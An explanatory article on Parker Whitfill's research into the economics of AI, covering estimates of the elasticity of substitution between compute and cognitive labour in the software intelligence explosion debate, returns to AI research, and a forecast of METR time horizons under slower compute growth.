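# Parker Whitfill: career and research on the economics of AI

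## Who Parker Whitfill is and the debate he joined in 2025

Parker Whitfill is a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies the economics of artificial intelligence. In his best-known paper, written in 2025, he and the Yale economist Cheryl Wu examine whether a shortage of computing power ("compute") would stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves. He has also worked on forecasts of AI capability. With staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, he has studied the gap between benchmark scores and real software work.

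METR's profile page, *Parker Whitfill*, lists the same three interests: how benchmarks diverge from real-world capability, how AI would develop if growth in compute slowed, and whether the compute that experiments need would hold back an intelligence explosion. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, Whitfill first asked for money for course buyouts. He then changed the request to general career support or money for experiments, because he thought it increasingly likely that he would soon leave his doctorate at MIT. Over the previous twelve months he had raised $20,000 for research expenses from a funder he calls "EV" and $10,000 from the payments company Stripe. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear whether he has left. Little about his earlier education is public, and neither page mentions a previous degree.

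Writing informally on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill questioned whether self-improving AI would lock in the lead of whichever company or country developed it first. Suppose, he wrote, that OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the steps in between. He asked whether anyone had shown that OpenAI could prevent this by legal or technical means.

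Wu, his co-author on the compute paper, is a doctoral candidate at Yale and a research scholar at the nonprofit GovAI, where she works on the economics of AI and on competition between the United States and China, according to GovAI's *Cheryl Wu* page. Her CV, *Cheryl Wu* (2026), lists growth and trade as her fields. Anson Ho is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Anson Ho* page lists 2026 articles that he wrote with Wu on Chinese AI companies. Joel Becker trained in economics, worked on METR's technical staff and now runs a company called Qally's. He also helped lead an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Joel Becker*. Ben Snodin worked with Whitfill on the forecast for slower compute growth.

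### A feedback loop that needs experiments

Whitfill's paper with Wu contributed to the debate about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

The loop starts when AI systems become good enough to do the cognitive labour of AI research, meaning the thinking that people do now. They find an algorithm that halves the compute needed to run each AI researcher. The same chips can then run twice as many of them, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement. If the next halving takes less than twice the research effort of the last, it arrives sooner, and the one after that may arrive sooner still. If it takes more than twice the effort, progress slows. The process could be fast because no step requires building a chip factory.

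Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had argued in an earlier report that such an explosion might happen. He thought it could take AI from human level to far beyond it in months or years, too quickly for society to prepare for dangers such as an AI takeover or a coup carried out with AI. His *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought in April 2025, addressed what he considered the best objection.

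According to the objection, machine learning researchers seldom know in advance which ideas will work, so they have to run experiments, which take compute. A large staff of AI researchers could plan experiments better and waste fewer of them. But once the plans are about as good as they can be, extra researchers would only wait for the same chips. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so each advance needs more experiments than the one before. If research compute (the compute used for experiments) stayed fixed, progress would therefore slow even if the AI researchers were very numerous and clever.

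As stated, the objection is not quantified. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that experiments matter, but they disagree about how far thinking can substitute for them. Economists have a standard way to measure this.

### The elasticity of substitution, with numbers

The measure is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which describes how readily one input replaces another. Economists usually estimate it from how firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5. The two inputs are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

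To see what σ implies for AI research, Davidson used the CES production function, a formula that turns two inputs into output with the same elasticity at every input mix:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

K is research compute, L is cognitive labour, and Y is the research input they produce together, which Davidson interprets as the pace of software progress. The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labour. In a simple example, K, L and Y all equal 1 today, the inputs have equal weight, and labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and Y rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, Y rises to the square root of 100, which is 10. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and Y rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2.

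The gap widens as labour grows:

| Cognitive labour, with compute fixed | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 30 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 10,000 times today's | 2,550 | 100 | 15 | 2 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving the compute term as the ceiling. Davidson's main illustration is the column for σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

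A thirty-fold speedup is still very fast, enough to fit a year of progress into about twelve days. But that is the maximum speed before ideas get harder to find, and even 10,000 times the labour would get research only about halfway there.

The ceiling is quite sensitive to the weight α, which Davidson treats as less important than ρ and keeps at one half throughout. If compute has a weight of one quarter instead, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 rises from 32 to 1,024. When the formula is scaled to today's inputs, the natural choice for α is compute's share of research spending. In a forum comment, Whitfill cited a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. Those figures put compute's share at about 59%, which lowers the ceiling from 32 to roughly 14. Two people who agree on σ can therefore still disagree about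 the top speed by a large factor.

### Davidson's answer to the objection

Researchers at Epoch AI had already quantified the objection. They said they knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval (2014) had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, they argued, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before software efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson could not tell exactly how they had reached this, but his own reconstruction gave a top speed about six times today's. Other economic estimates, as he understood them, ranged from ρ = −1.2 to ρ = −0.15, which puts the top speed between 2 and 100 times today's.

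He thought all of these figures overstated how much of a bottleneck compute would be, partly because they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many powers of ten, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. Most of the estimates also describe the short run, and the economy looks closer to Cobb-Douglas over longer periods. Davidson took from the growth economist Charles Jones the explanation that firms, given time, invent new ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days. These arguments are a reason to distrust a low σ, but they don't show what the right value is.

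The economic estimates also describe only what happens when a firm adds workers, not what happens when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cited a small survey, then unpublished, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, a staff of excellent humans would already reach the maximum speed that σ = 0.7 allows for an infinite number of superintelligences, which makes 0.7 hard to believe.

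He next questions whether compute is the fixed input. Research needs experiments, and a more efficient algorithm lets a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. Both inputs would then grow during an intelligence explosion, and the objection's premise would be false. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, whose size grows with that of the largest models being trained. Better software does not allow more of these if the largest models keep growing to use all the available hardware.

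Davidson replied that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller runs. He also pointed out that over the previous ten years the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments had fallen, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed. This second point counts against the view that near-frontier experiments alone set the pace. It is weaker against a milder complementarity between experiments and labour, because AI companies hired heavily in the same decade and the extra labour could have made up for the missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depends heavily on whether they assume that the relevant input is compute or near-frontier experiments.

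Davidson gave most weight to two further points. First, the top speeds implied by the economic estimates seemed too low to him. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with almost unlimited skilled labour (run smaller tests, stop bad ones early, tune every layer of the software), he found a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is a judgement about a situation nobody has seen, and he granted that a sceptic could simply accept the low limit. Second, AI may have several routes to improvement, such as better training data or better tools built around existing models, and only one of them needs to work without depending heavily on compute. The CES formula describes a single process held back by its scarcest input, but Davidson expected researchers to switch to whichever process was held back least.

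He concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, he argued, compute makes little difference early in an intelligence explosion but a large difference later. "Little" is an understatement, since with a thousand times today's labour, the formula gives a speed-up of about 32 if ρ is 0 and about 10 if ρ is −0.2.

In a note he called rough, he also tentatively put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (the compute used to train a model, adjusted for how well the algorithms use it) in under a year and without new hardware.

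A rough calculation shows what σ would have to be. In another forum comment, Whitfill used an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms double in efficiency about every eight months. At that pace a 100,000-fold gain takes eleven years, so achieving it in one year requires progress to be eleven times faster on average. Under equal weights, progress at σ = 0.7 can speed up at most about sixfold, which makes this impossible. It would take about 1,300 times today's cognitive labour at σ = 0.83 and about 120 times at σ = 1, and both figures ignore ideas getting harder to find. A modest difference in σ, well within the error of most economic estimates, therefore determines whether the event Davidson had in mind is impossible or only difficult.

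The main estimate of σ in the debate still came from manufacturing plants. Davidson argued that σ should be higher in AI research than in, for example, a washing-machine factory, which would gain far less from perfecting every step of production and has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. But nobody had measured σ for AI. Whitfill and Wu set out to replace the manufacturing figure with an estimate from AI companies, based on how much researcher labor and compute the companies had used and what they had paid for each.

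## 2025: estimating whether cognitive labour can replace research compute

Whitfill and Wu first published their estimate as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, in response to Davidson's article for Forethought. They rated their confidence as medium and warned that the data relied on a good amount of guesswork and the data work on some "vibecoding" (letting an AI system write the code with little checking). Readers raised objections in the comments. Whitfill and Wu then posted a formal paper on the preprint server arXiv in July 2025 and a revised version on 16 August. The main estimates are the same in the post and the paper, but the conclusions differ.

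### What an explosion would require

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe software progress with one equation:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K_res, L)^λ

A is algorithmic quality, or how much capability AI software gets from a given amount of computing power. F is research effort, a CES function of research compute K_res and cognitive labour L in which γ is the weight on compute. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way, so doubling effort may less than double progress. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. Ideas get easier to find when φ is above 1 and harder to find when it is below 1, in which case constant research effort yields shrinking percentage gains.

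Suppose that someone then builds an AI that can fully replace a human researcher and needs c units of compute to run. A company with H human researchers, and with K_inf of compute for running models, has this much cognitive labour:

L = H + A · K_inf / c

A rise in A now adds AI researchers, who raise A further. Whitfill and Wu hold everything else fixed, including the hardware, and ask when the growth rate of A would keep rising. The answer depends on σ:

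| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Example: φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so it explodes |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8, so it does not |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, so it does not |

If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute. Once there are enough AI researchers, research effort grows in proportion to A, and dA/dt in proportion to A^(φ+λ). Growth accelerates if φ+λ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−γ), so the exponent falls to φ+λ(1−γ). If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of compute limits research effort. Eventually only the A^φ term can still grow, so an explosion requires φ alone to be above 1.

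Whitfill and Wu think φ > 1 is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. They think φ + λ > 1 is possible, citing a survey by Epoch AI researchers that found mixed evidence. So in their model an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below.

In practice, the threshold at σ = 1 is less sharp. The conditions concern growth that accelerates without end, whereas Davidson defined an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain within a year. With σ = 0.95 and equal weights, research effort can rise to about 500,000 times today's level. An explosion could therefore fail to meet the conditions and still have very large effects before it slowed down. But when σ is near 0, extra labour achieves almost nothing from the start.

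### Getting σ from what companies buy

Nobody can observe σ directly, but a company's purchases give it away if the company is trying to save money. Suppose it wants a certain amount of research effort and pays a wage w and a price r per unit of compute. It picks the mix of staff and chips that minimises wH + rK_res. At the cheapest mix, another dollar of compute adds as much as another dollar of staff, which for the CES function means:

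(γ / (1 − γ)) · (K_res / H)^(−1/σ) = r / w

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(K_res / H) = σ · ln(w / r) + σ · ln(γ / (1 − γ))

The slope of the line is σ. Whitfill and Wu's derivation assumes that all research labour before 2025 was human, which they consider borderline for 2024.

They also wrote down a second version of the model, in which the scarce input is near-frontier experiments instead of compute as such. The number of these that a company can run is

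E = x · K_res / K_tra

where K_tra is training compute and x measures how well small runs predict large ones. If a run at a thousandth of full size is enough, x is 1,000. An experiment then costs r · K_tra / x, and the same cost minimisation leads to

ln(K_res / H) = constant + σ · ln(w / r) + (1 − σ) · ln K_tra

In the regression, the only change is that training compute enters as a control.

The data run to 2024, starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Those spans add up to 25 company-years, although the regressions use 27. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Company accounts give reliable average pay for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled in the remaining wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced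 compute at the hourly rent of the graphics chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed. They added up training compute by company and year from Epoch AI's list of notable models, and carried over the previous year's figure when a company released no major model.

Research compute is the weakest variable. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

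### Two estimates on opposite sides of 1

With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Taken literally, this estimate means that research compute per employee rose about sixfold each time the price of labour doubled relative to that of compute. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

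The standard errors allow for correlation within each company, but four companies are few for that method. A second set of standard errors also accounts for errors in the data, simulated using the authors' judgement of how uncertain each variable is. These are larger, at 0.66 and 0.42, but each estimate is still more than two standard errors from 1.

Davidson summarised the reason for the gap in *All of Tom_Davidson's Comments + Replies*, and Whitfill agreed with him. Compute became much cheaper while wages changed little. If compute and labour were complements, companies would have bought somewhat more compute but spent a growing share of their research budgets on people. That share didn't grow, which suggests they are substitutes. However, near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If companies were buying these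 experiments rather than just compute, the rising share of spending on compute suggests complements, because companies seem to have paid more for something they couldn't do without.

Davidson added that in the published charts, compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, so he found the case that compute and cognitive labour are complements weaker than he would have expected.

### How robust the estimates are

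Whitfill and Wu report that the results stayed "qualitatively similar" in every variation they tried, with substitutes in the first version and complements in the second. The appendix supports this for near-frontier experiments but only partly for raw compute (standard errors in brackets):

| Variation | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
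| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices adjusted | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A third factor, such as researchers becoming more productive, could have raised both their pay and the compute they used. The estimates in the last row therefore use only the part of the wage variation that tracks local pay for skilled workers. The estimate for raw compute barely changes.

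Two other rows are less reassuring. From 2020 onwards, when AI companies looked most like they do now, the raw-compute estimate is less than one standard error above 1. With adjusted compute prices it falls to 0.89, which would make compute and cognitive labour complements, though it is statistically compatible with exactly 1. The difference from 2.58 matters by the paper's own criterion, because the conditions for an explosion change at σ = 1.

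The stability of the near-frontier column is also weaker evidence than it seems. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the ratio K_res / K_tra and the number of near-frontier experiments never change. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

Substituting K_tra / 3 for K_res in the second regression puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which leaves a regression of headcount on relative wages and training compute. The estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, companies employed about 0.1% more people when the relative wage was 1% higher. The number of experiments they chose to run, which σ is supposed to describe, does not affect this estimate. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that comes from having training compute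 on both sides.

This weakens the argument Whitfill and Wu used to choose between the versions. In the forum post, they wrote that they would choose the near-frontier-experiments version if they had to, and they concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. They reasoned that if the raw-compute version were right, controlling for training compute should not have changed the coefficient on relative wages, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They called this logic "far from airtight", since adding a control can make the estimate worse when both versions are wrong.

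Any error in a training compute figure affects both the control and the research compute figure. Training compute and relative wages both rose over the decade, so such errors would pull the wage coefficient down even if the raw-compute version were correct. It is unclear how much of the coefficient's fall they explain, but the figures are rough enough that the effect could be large.

The August paper still includes the argument about the control but also says the raw-compute version has relatively better data, and it does not treat either version as the better one overall. It concludes that the feasibility of an explosion depends heavily on whether progress requires frontier-scale experiments.

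### Cheaper experiments

In Whitfill and Wu's equations, better software produces more AI researchers but no more experiments. Davidson objected in the comments, as he had in his article, that it should produce both. The growth equation then becomes:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(A · K_res, A · K_inf / c)^λ

The CES function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. The right-hand side grows in proportion to A^(φ+λ), so the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1, even when σ is below 1. The example in the first table, with φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, would now explode at any σ.

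Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, expected efficiency to improve less for experiments than for cognitive labour. Davidson responded by giving each kind of efficiency its own equation. Whitfill worked out that when σ is below 1, the slower kind holds back the other, so an explosion in cognitive labour requires φ + λ > 1 for both, unless human effort alone is enough, which is unlikely. He said the exchange had changed his view, and concluded that the distinction between complements and substitutes matters only if one kind of efficiency would explode and the other would not.

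The objection does not carry over directly to near-frontier experiments, because A cancels out of the ratio of research compute to training compute. Whitfill suggested that a laboratory might get round this by pausing capability gains in its largest models and training models of fixed capability with less and less compute, so that experiments would also need less compute. Davidson endorsed the idea. Whether researchers could learn enough while capability was held fixed is an empirical question, and Whitfill said he needed to think about it more.

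If software makes experiments cheaper, the raw-compute estimate needs correcting too, because the effective price of compute fell faster than the price of chips. In his reply to Davidson, Whitfill assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, re-ran the regression and got σ = 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. The appendix row with adjusted compute prices has the same figures, so it is almost certainly the same calculation.

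The equation he posted leaves out a term, however. Better software lowers the price of effective compute from r to r/A, but it also raises the amount that a company gets from its chips, from K_res to A · K_res. Cost minimisation therefore gives

ln(A · K_res / H) = σ · ln(w · A / r) + σ · ln(γ / (1 − γ))

and Whitfill's version has A only on the right. A rough calculation gives the size of the omission. If everything grew at a steady rate, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 together imply that relative wages rose about 1.7-fold a year and research compute per employee about fourfold. Putting A on both sides then gives a σ of about 1.5. The exact number depends on the assumption of steady growth, but the correction clearly moves the estimate back above 1. The appendix row that seems to contradict the finding of substitutes probably doesn't.

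### Doubts about the data and the companies

An objection first made on Twitter concerned the size of the compute figures. Epoch AI's list, which covers only notable models, implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 was worth about $30 million, but the reported figure for 2024 alone was $1 billion. The commenter also wondered how OpenAI could have spent $3 billion on training that year, enough for 50 models the size of GPT-4, and suspected that much of this "training" was experimentation.

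Whitfill, expanding on a reply by Wu, answered that a constant undercount would not change the slope of the line. If true research compute were always 30 times the estimate, the line would only shift up. This holds as long as the undercount is unrelated to relative wages. But relative wages rose over the decade, and if companies also did a growing share of their computing on models and experiments that were never publicly listed, the raw-compute σ of 2.58 would be too low. Whitfill accepted that the discrepancy should make people less certain of the estimates.

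Another commenter questioned whether AI companies minimise costs as the derivation requires. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, yet Anthropic spends more on chips. Under Cobb-Douglas, spending should be proportional to these contributions, but on the commenter's figures the two ratios differed by a factor of nine. Whitfill replied with OpenAI's reported spending on salaries and research compute, which reduces the gap to a factor of between three and four.

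A company might depart from the cheapest mix for ordinary reasons. It can absorb only so many new employees a year, it may get chips through an investment deal instead of at market prices, and it may stockpile chips for later. In forum comments, Whitfill conceded that hiring costs and bulk discounts could bias the estimate of σ, particularly if they changed over time, and proposed controlling for the previous year's headcount as a partial remedy. He also agreed that σ might change. If it fell as AI labour became abundant, an explosion could begin and then stop when σ dropped below 1.

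The model also treats all workers as equally skilled and fast. A commenter argued that even if hiring more people can't replace compute, smarter or faster researchers might, and AI companies have never been able to hire many of them. Whitfill agreed that the model ignores this. Any estimate from past hiring is limited because the data describe adding more humans of roughly the same ability, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve researchers unlike any that a company has employed.

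Finally, the model covers only the period after AI can fully replace human researchers. Asked about earlier stages, Whitfill said that if research couldn't proceed without tasks that only humans can do, those tasks would always limit progress. In a milder case, human and AI work combine in Cobb-Douglas fashion and AI does a share s of the tasks. The condition for an explosion when σ is above 1 then becomes φ + sλ > 1. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, AI would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks. He offered this only as an illustration, since nobody knows how the two kinds of labour combine.

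The paper ends with plans to run randomised trials that would measure σ without relying on companies' past purchases, and to estimate φ and λ.

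## Late 2025: returns to AI research and a forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill and Anson Ho turned to φ and λ in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, an essay Epoch AI published in November 2025. They made new estimates of how much software improves when research effort grows, but spent most of the essay explaining why these estimates are weak. In the same month, Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker finished a paper on what happens to AI progress if companies can't keep adding compute at the current pace.

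### How much progress a doubling of research buys

Ho and Whitfill combine φ and λ into one number, the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles, so r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

The threshold for an explosion is r = 1, because once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce, which then produces r further doublings of efficiency. The condition r > 1 is equivalent to φ + λ > 1 in the paper with Wu, and the example in that paper (φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8) has an r of 1.33.

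Ho and Whitfill first measured research input by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward) and language modelling. For software progress, they had only an average yearly rate in each field. Better data are rare. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an earlier Epoch AI summary of such estimates, identifies computer chess as an exception because it has frequent measurements. The central estimate of r is above 1 but below 3 in all three fields, and highest for language models. The 90% ranges are wide and overlap, and Ho and Whitfill describe the estimates as straddling the threshold. These figures make an explosion look plausible but leave the question largely open.

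Their second estimate uses OpenAI's own inputs since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In natural-log rates, compute grew by 1.3 a year (3.7-fold), staff by 0.85 (2.3-fold) and software efficiency by 1.1 (threefold). If software progress has been steady, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

The weight of 0.67 is compute's share of research spending, which should equal its contribution to output in a competitive market. OpenAI's reported salaries and research compute for 2024 give a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill averaged the two estimates.

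The result is too close to 1 to say which side r is on. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a staff growth rate of only 1.6-fold a year, possibly for a different span of years, and estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Putting those figures into the same formula moves r above 1:

| Inputs | r | r divided by three |
|---|---|---|
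| As in the essay | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Staff grow 1.6-fold a year | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Both changes | 1.23 | 0.41 |

The last column allows for a shortage of compute. The estimate of r describes what happens when all research inputs double, but in a software-only explosion only labour grows. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a weight of two thirds on compute, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Labour has to double three times before research effort doubles once, so Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate of r by three. That puts them all below 1, including the ones from paper counts, because an explosion would need an r above 3 before the division.

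This correction depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which they offer as a baseline. If σ were above 1, r would not need to be divided, and if σ were below 1, no value of r would be enough. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fall on either side of 1. The correction also does not account for Davidson's argument, much of which Whitfill had accepted, that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. In that case, r alone determines the outcome.

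### Weak data and proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their measures of research input are incomplete. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research. Including it would probably raise r, because academia's staff and compute seem to have grown more slowly, so the same progress would come from fewer doublings of input. But ideas from outside the big companies may contribute little if they fail at the scale of the largest models.

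The output data are no better. The assumption of steady progress may be wrong, since progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier estimates of r also had a λ above 1, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider that unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is more reliable than the separate values of λ and φ.

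Their model comes from Charles Jones, who wrote it for whole economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Like the CES formula, it is untested at the growth rates of an explosion. With unlimited researchers, the model gives unlimited progress almost at once, but in reality experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which research input and existing software quality are complements, so a sudden increase in researchers can't raise software quality far above its current level. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate.

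Like the paper with Wu, the essay models an explosion as growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Intelligence matters too, since unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would change little. If extra intelligence is very valuable in research, the effective r is higher than the estimates. But if the output that matters is intelligence itself, r is lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than software efficiency.

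Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical analysis of existing data would add little and that experiments are now more worthwhile. They propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much each invents. This would directly measure how far people can make up for missing compute, which Whitfill and Wu had to infer from company purchases. They also propose testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. This would estimate x from the earlier paper, the factor by which a useful experiment can be smaller than a full-sized run. Finally, they want to separate the gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms. If most of the progress came from data, they would think an explosion less likely, though AI might improve data too, for example by filtering it or generating more varied problems.

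A reader replied that the plan might not be feasible, and that existing machine learning research probably covers much of what such experiments would show. The reader would rather study what keeps AI from doing research tasks, such as its need for many examples and difficulty learning on the job. That would help estimate when the feedback loop would start, but it wouldn't replace estimates of r and σ, which describe what happens once the loop is running. The feasibility objection is stronger, since Ho and Whitfill themselves point out that testing ideas at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Randomised budgets would be cheaper, but they would still involve human researchers and ordinary amounts of labour per chip, conditions far from those of an explosion.

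### Why slower compute growth would slow AI agents

The paper with Snodin and Becker is about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, and Whitfill and his colleagues asked what would happen to the time horizon if compute growth slowed. Whitfill worked out the theory and did most of the data analysis and writing.

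They start with two equations, given here in the notation of the paper with Wu, with T for the time horizon:

T = f(A · K_tra)

dA/dt ∝ A^φ · K_res^λ

In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality. In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, and φ is below 1, so ideas get harder to find. If a 1% rise in A · K_tra lengthens the time horizon by s%, then

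growth of T = s × (growth of K_tra + growth of A)

The second equation links the growth of A to research compute. Dividing it by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to K_res^λ / A^(1−φ). When the growth rate is high, A rises quickly and the denominator pulls the rate down. When it is low, growing compute pulls it up. It settles where the two effects cancel:

growth of A = r × growth of K_res

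Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the gap from this steady rate halves within months, so they ignore the transition. If training and research compute also keep constant shares of the total, both grow at the same rate as the total:

growth of T = s × (1 + r) × growth of total compute

Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, s must have been constant too. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it will stay constant, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

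These equations do not include labour, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would add nothing. The model therefore rules out a software-only intelligence explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and his coauthors state. They say the forecast holds only if compute is the real constraint, or until an explosion begins. Because the model assumes there is no such explosion, the forecast can't count as evidence that one won't happen.

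The assumption also fits awkwardly with the paper with Wu. In that paper, labour was useless without more experiments only in the version based on near-frontier experiments. In that version, if training and research compute keep constant shares, the number of near-frontier experiments never grows, and the growth rate of A would fall towards zero. The slowdown paper keeps the conclusion that labour doesn't help but uses raw compute as the input.

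### The test on two model families

If s is constant, plotting log time horizon against log training compute should give a straight line for any set of models built with the same algorithms, with the same slope for every set. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

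A single slope fitted to all 30 data points accounts for most of the variation, with an R² of 0.906 after allowing for a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The trend flattens at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same amount of text, so some sizes used their training compute more efficiently than others. Adjusting for this raises the R² to 0.949. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon a little under three times as long.

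Whitfill and colleagues don't regard this as decisive, since it covers only two families and still shows some flattening. It also tests only the first equation, so it doesn't show that slower growth in research compute would slow algorithmic progress. With an r of 0.95, algorithmic progress accounts for nearly half of the growth in the time horizon. If algorithmic progress continued at its old pace, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about a quarter instead of a half.

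### The forecast and its variants

Whitfill and colleagues based their figures for past compute on OpenAI's research and training spending from 2018 to 2025, which they reconstructed from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep growing at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 pace. In this forecast, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, after which its growth slows.

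In this scenario, AI agents can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows. The authors call the scenario mainly illustrative, and they released a web tool that produces a forecast for any other compute path.

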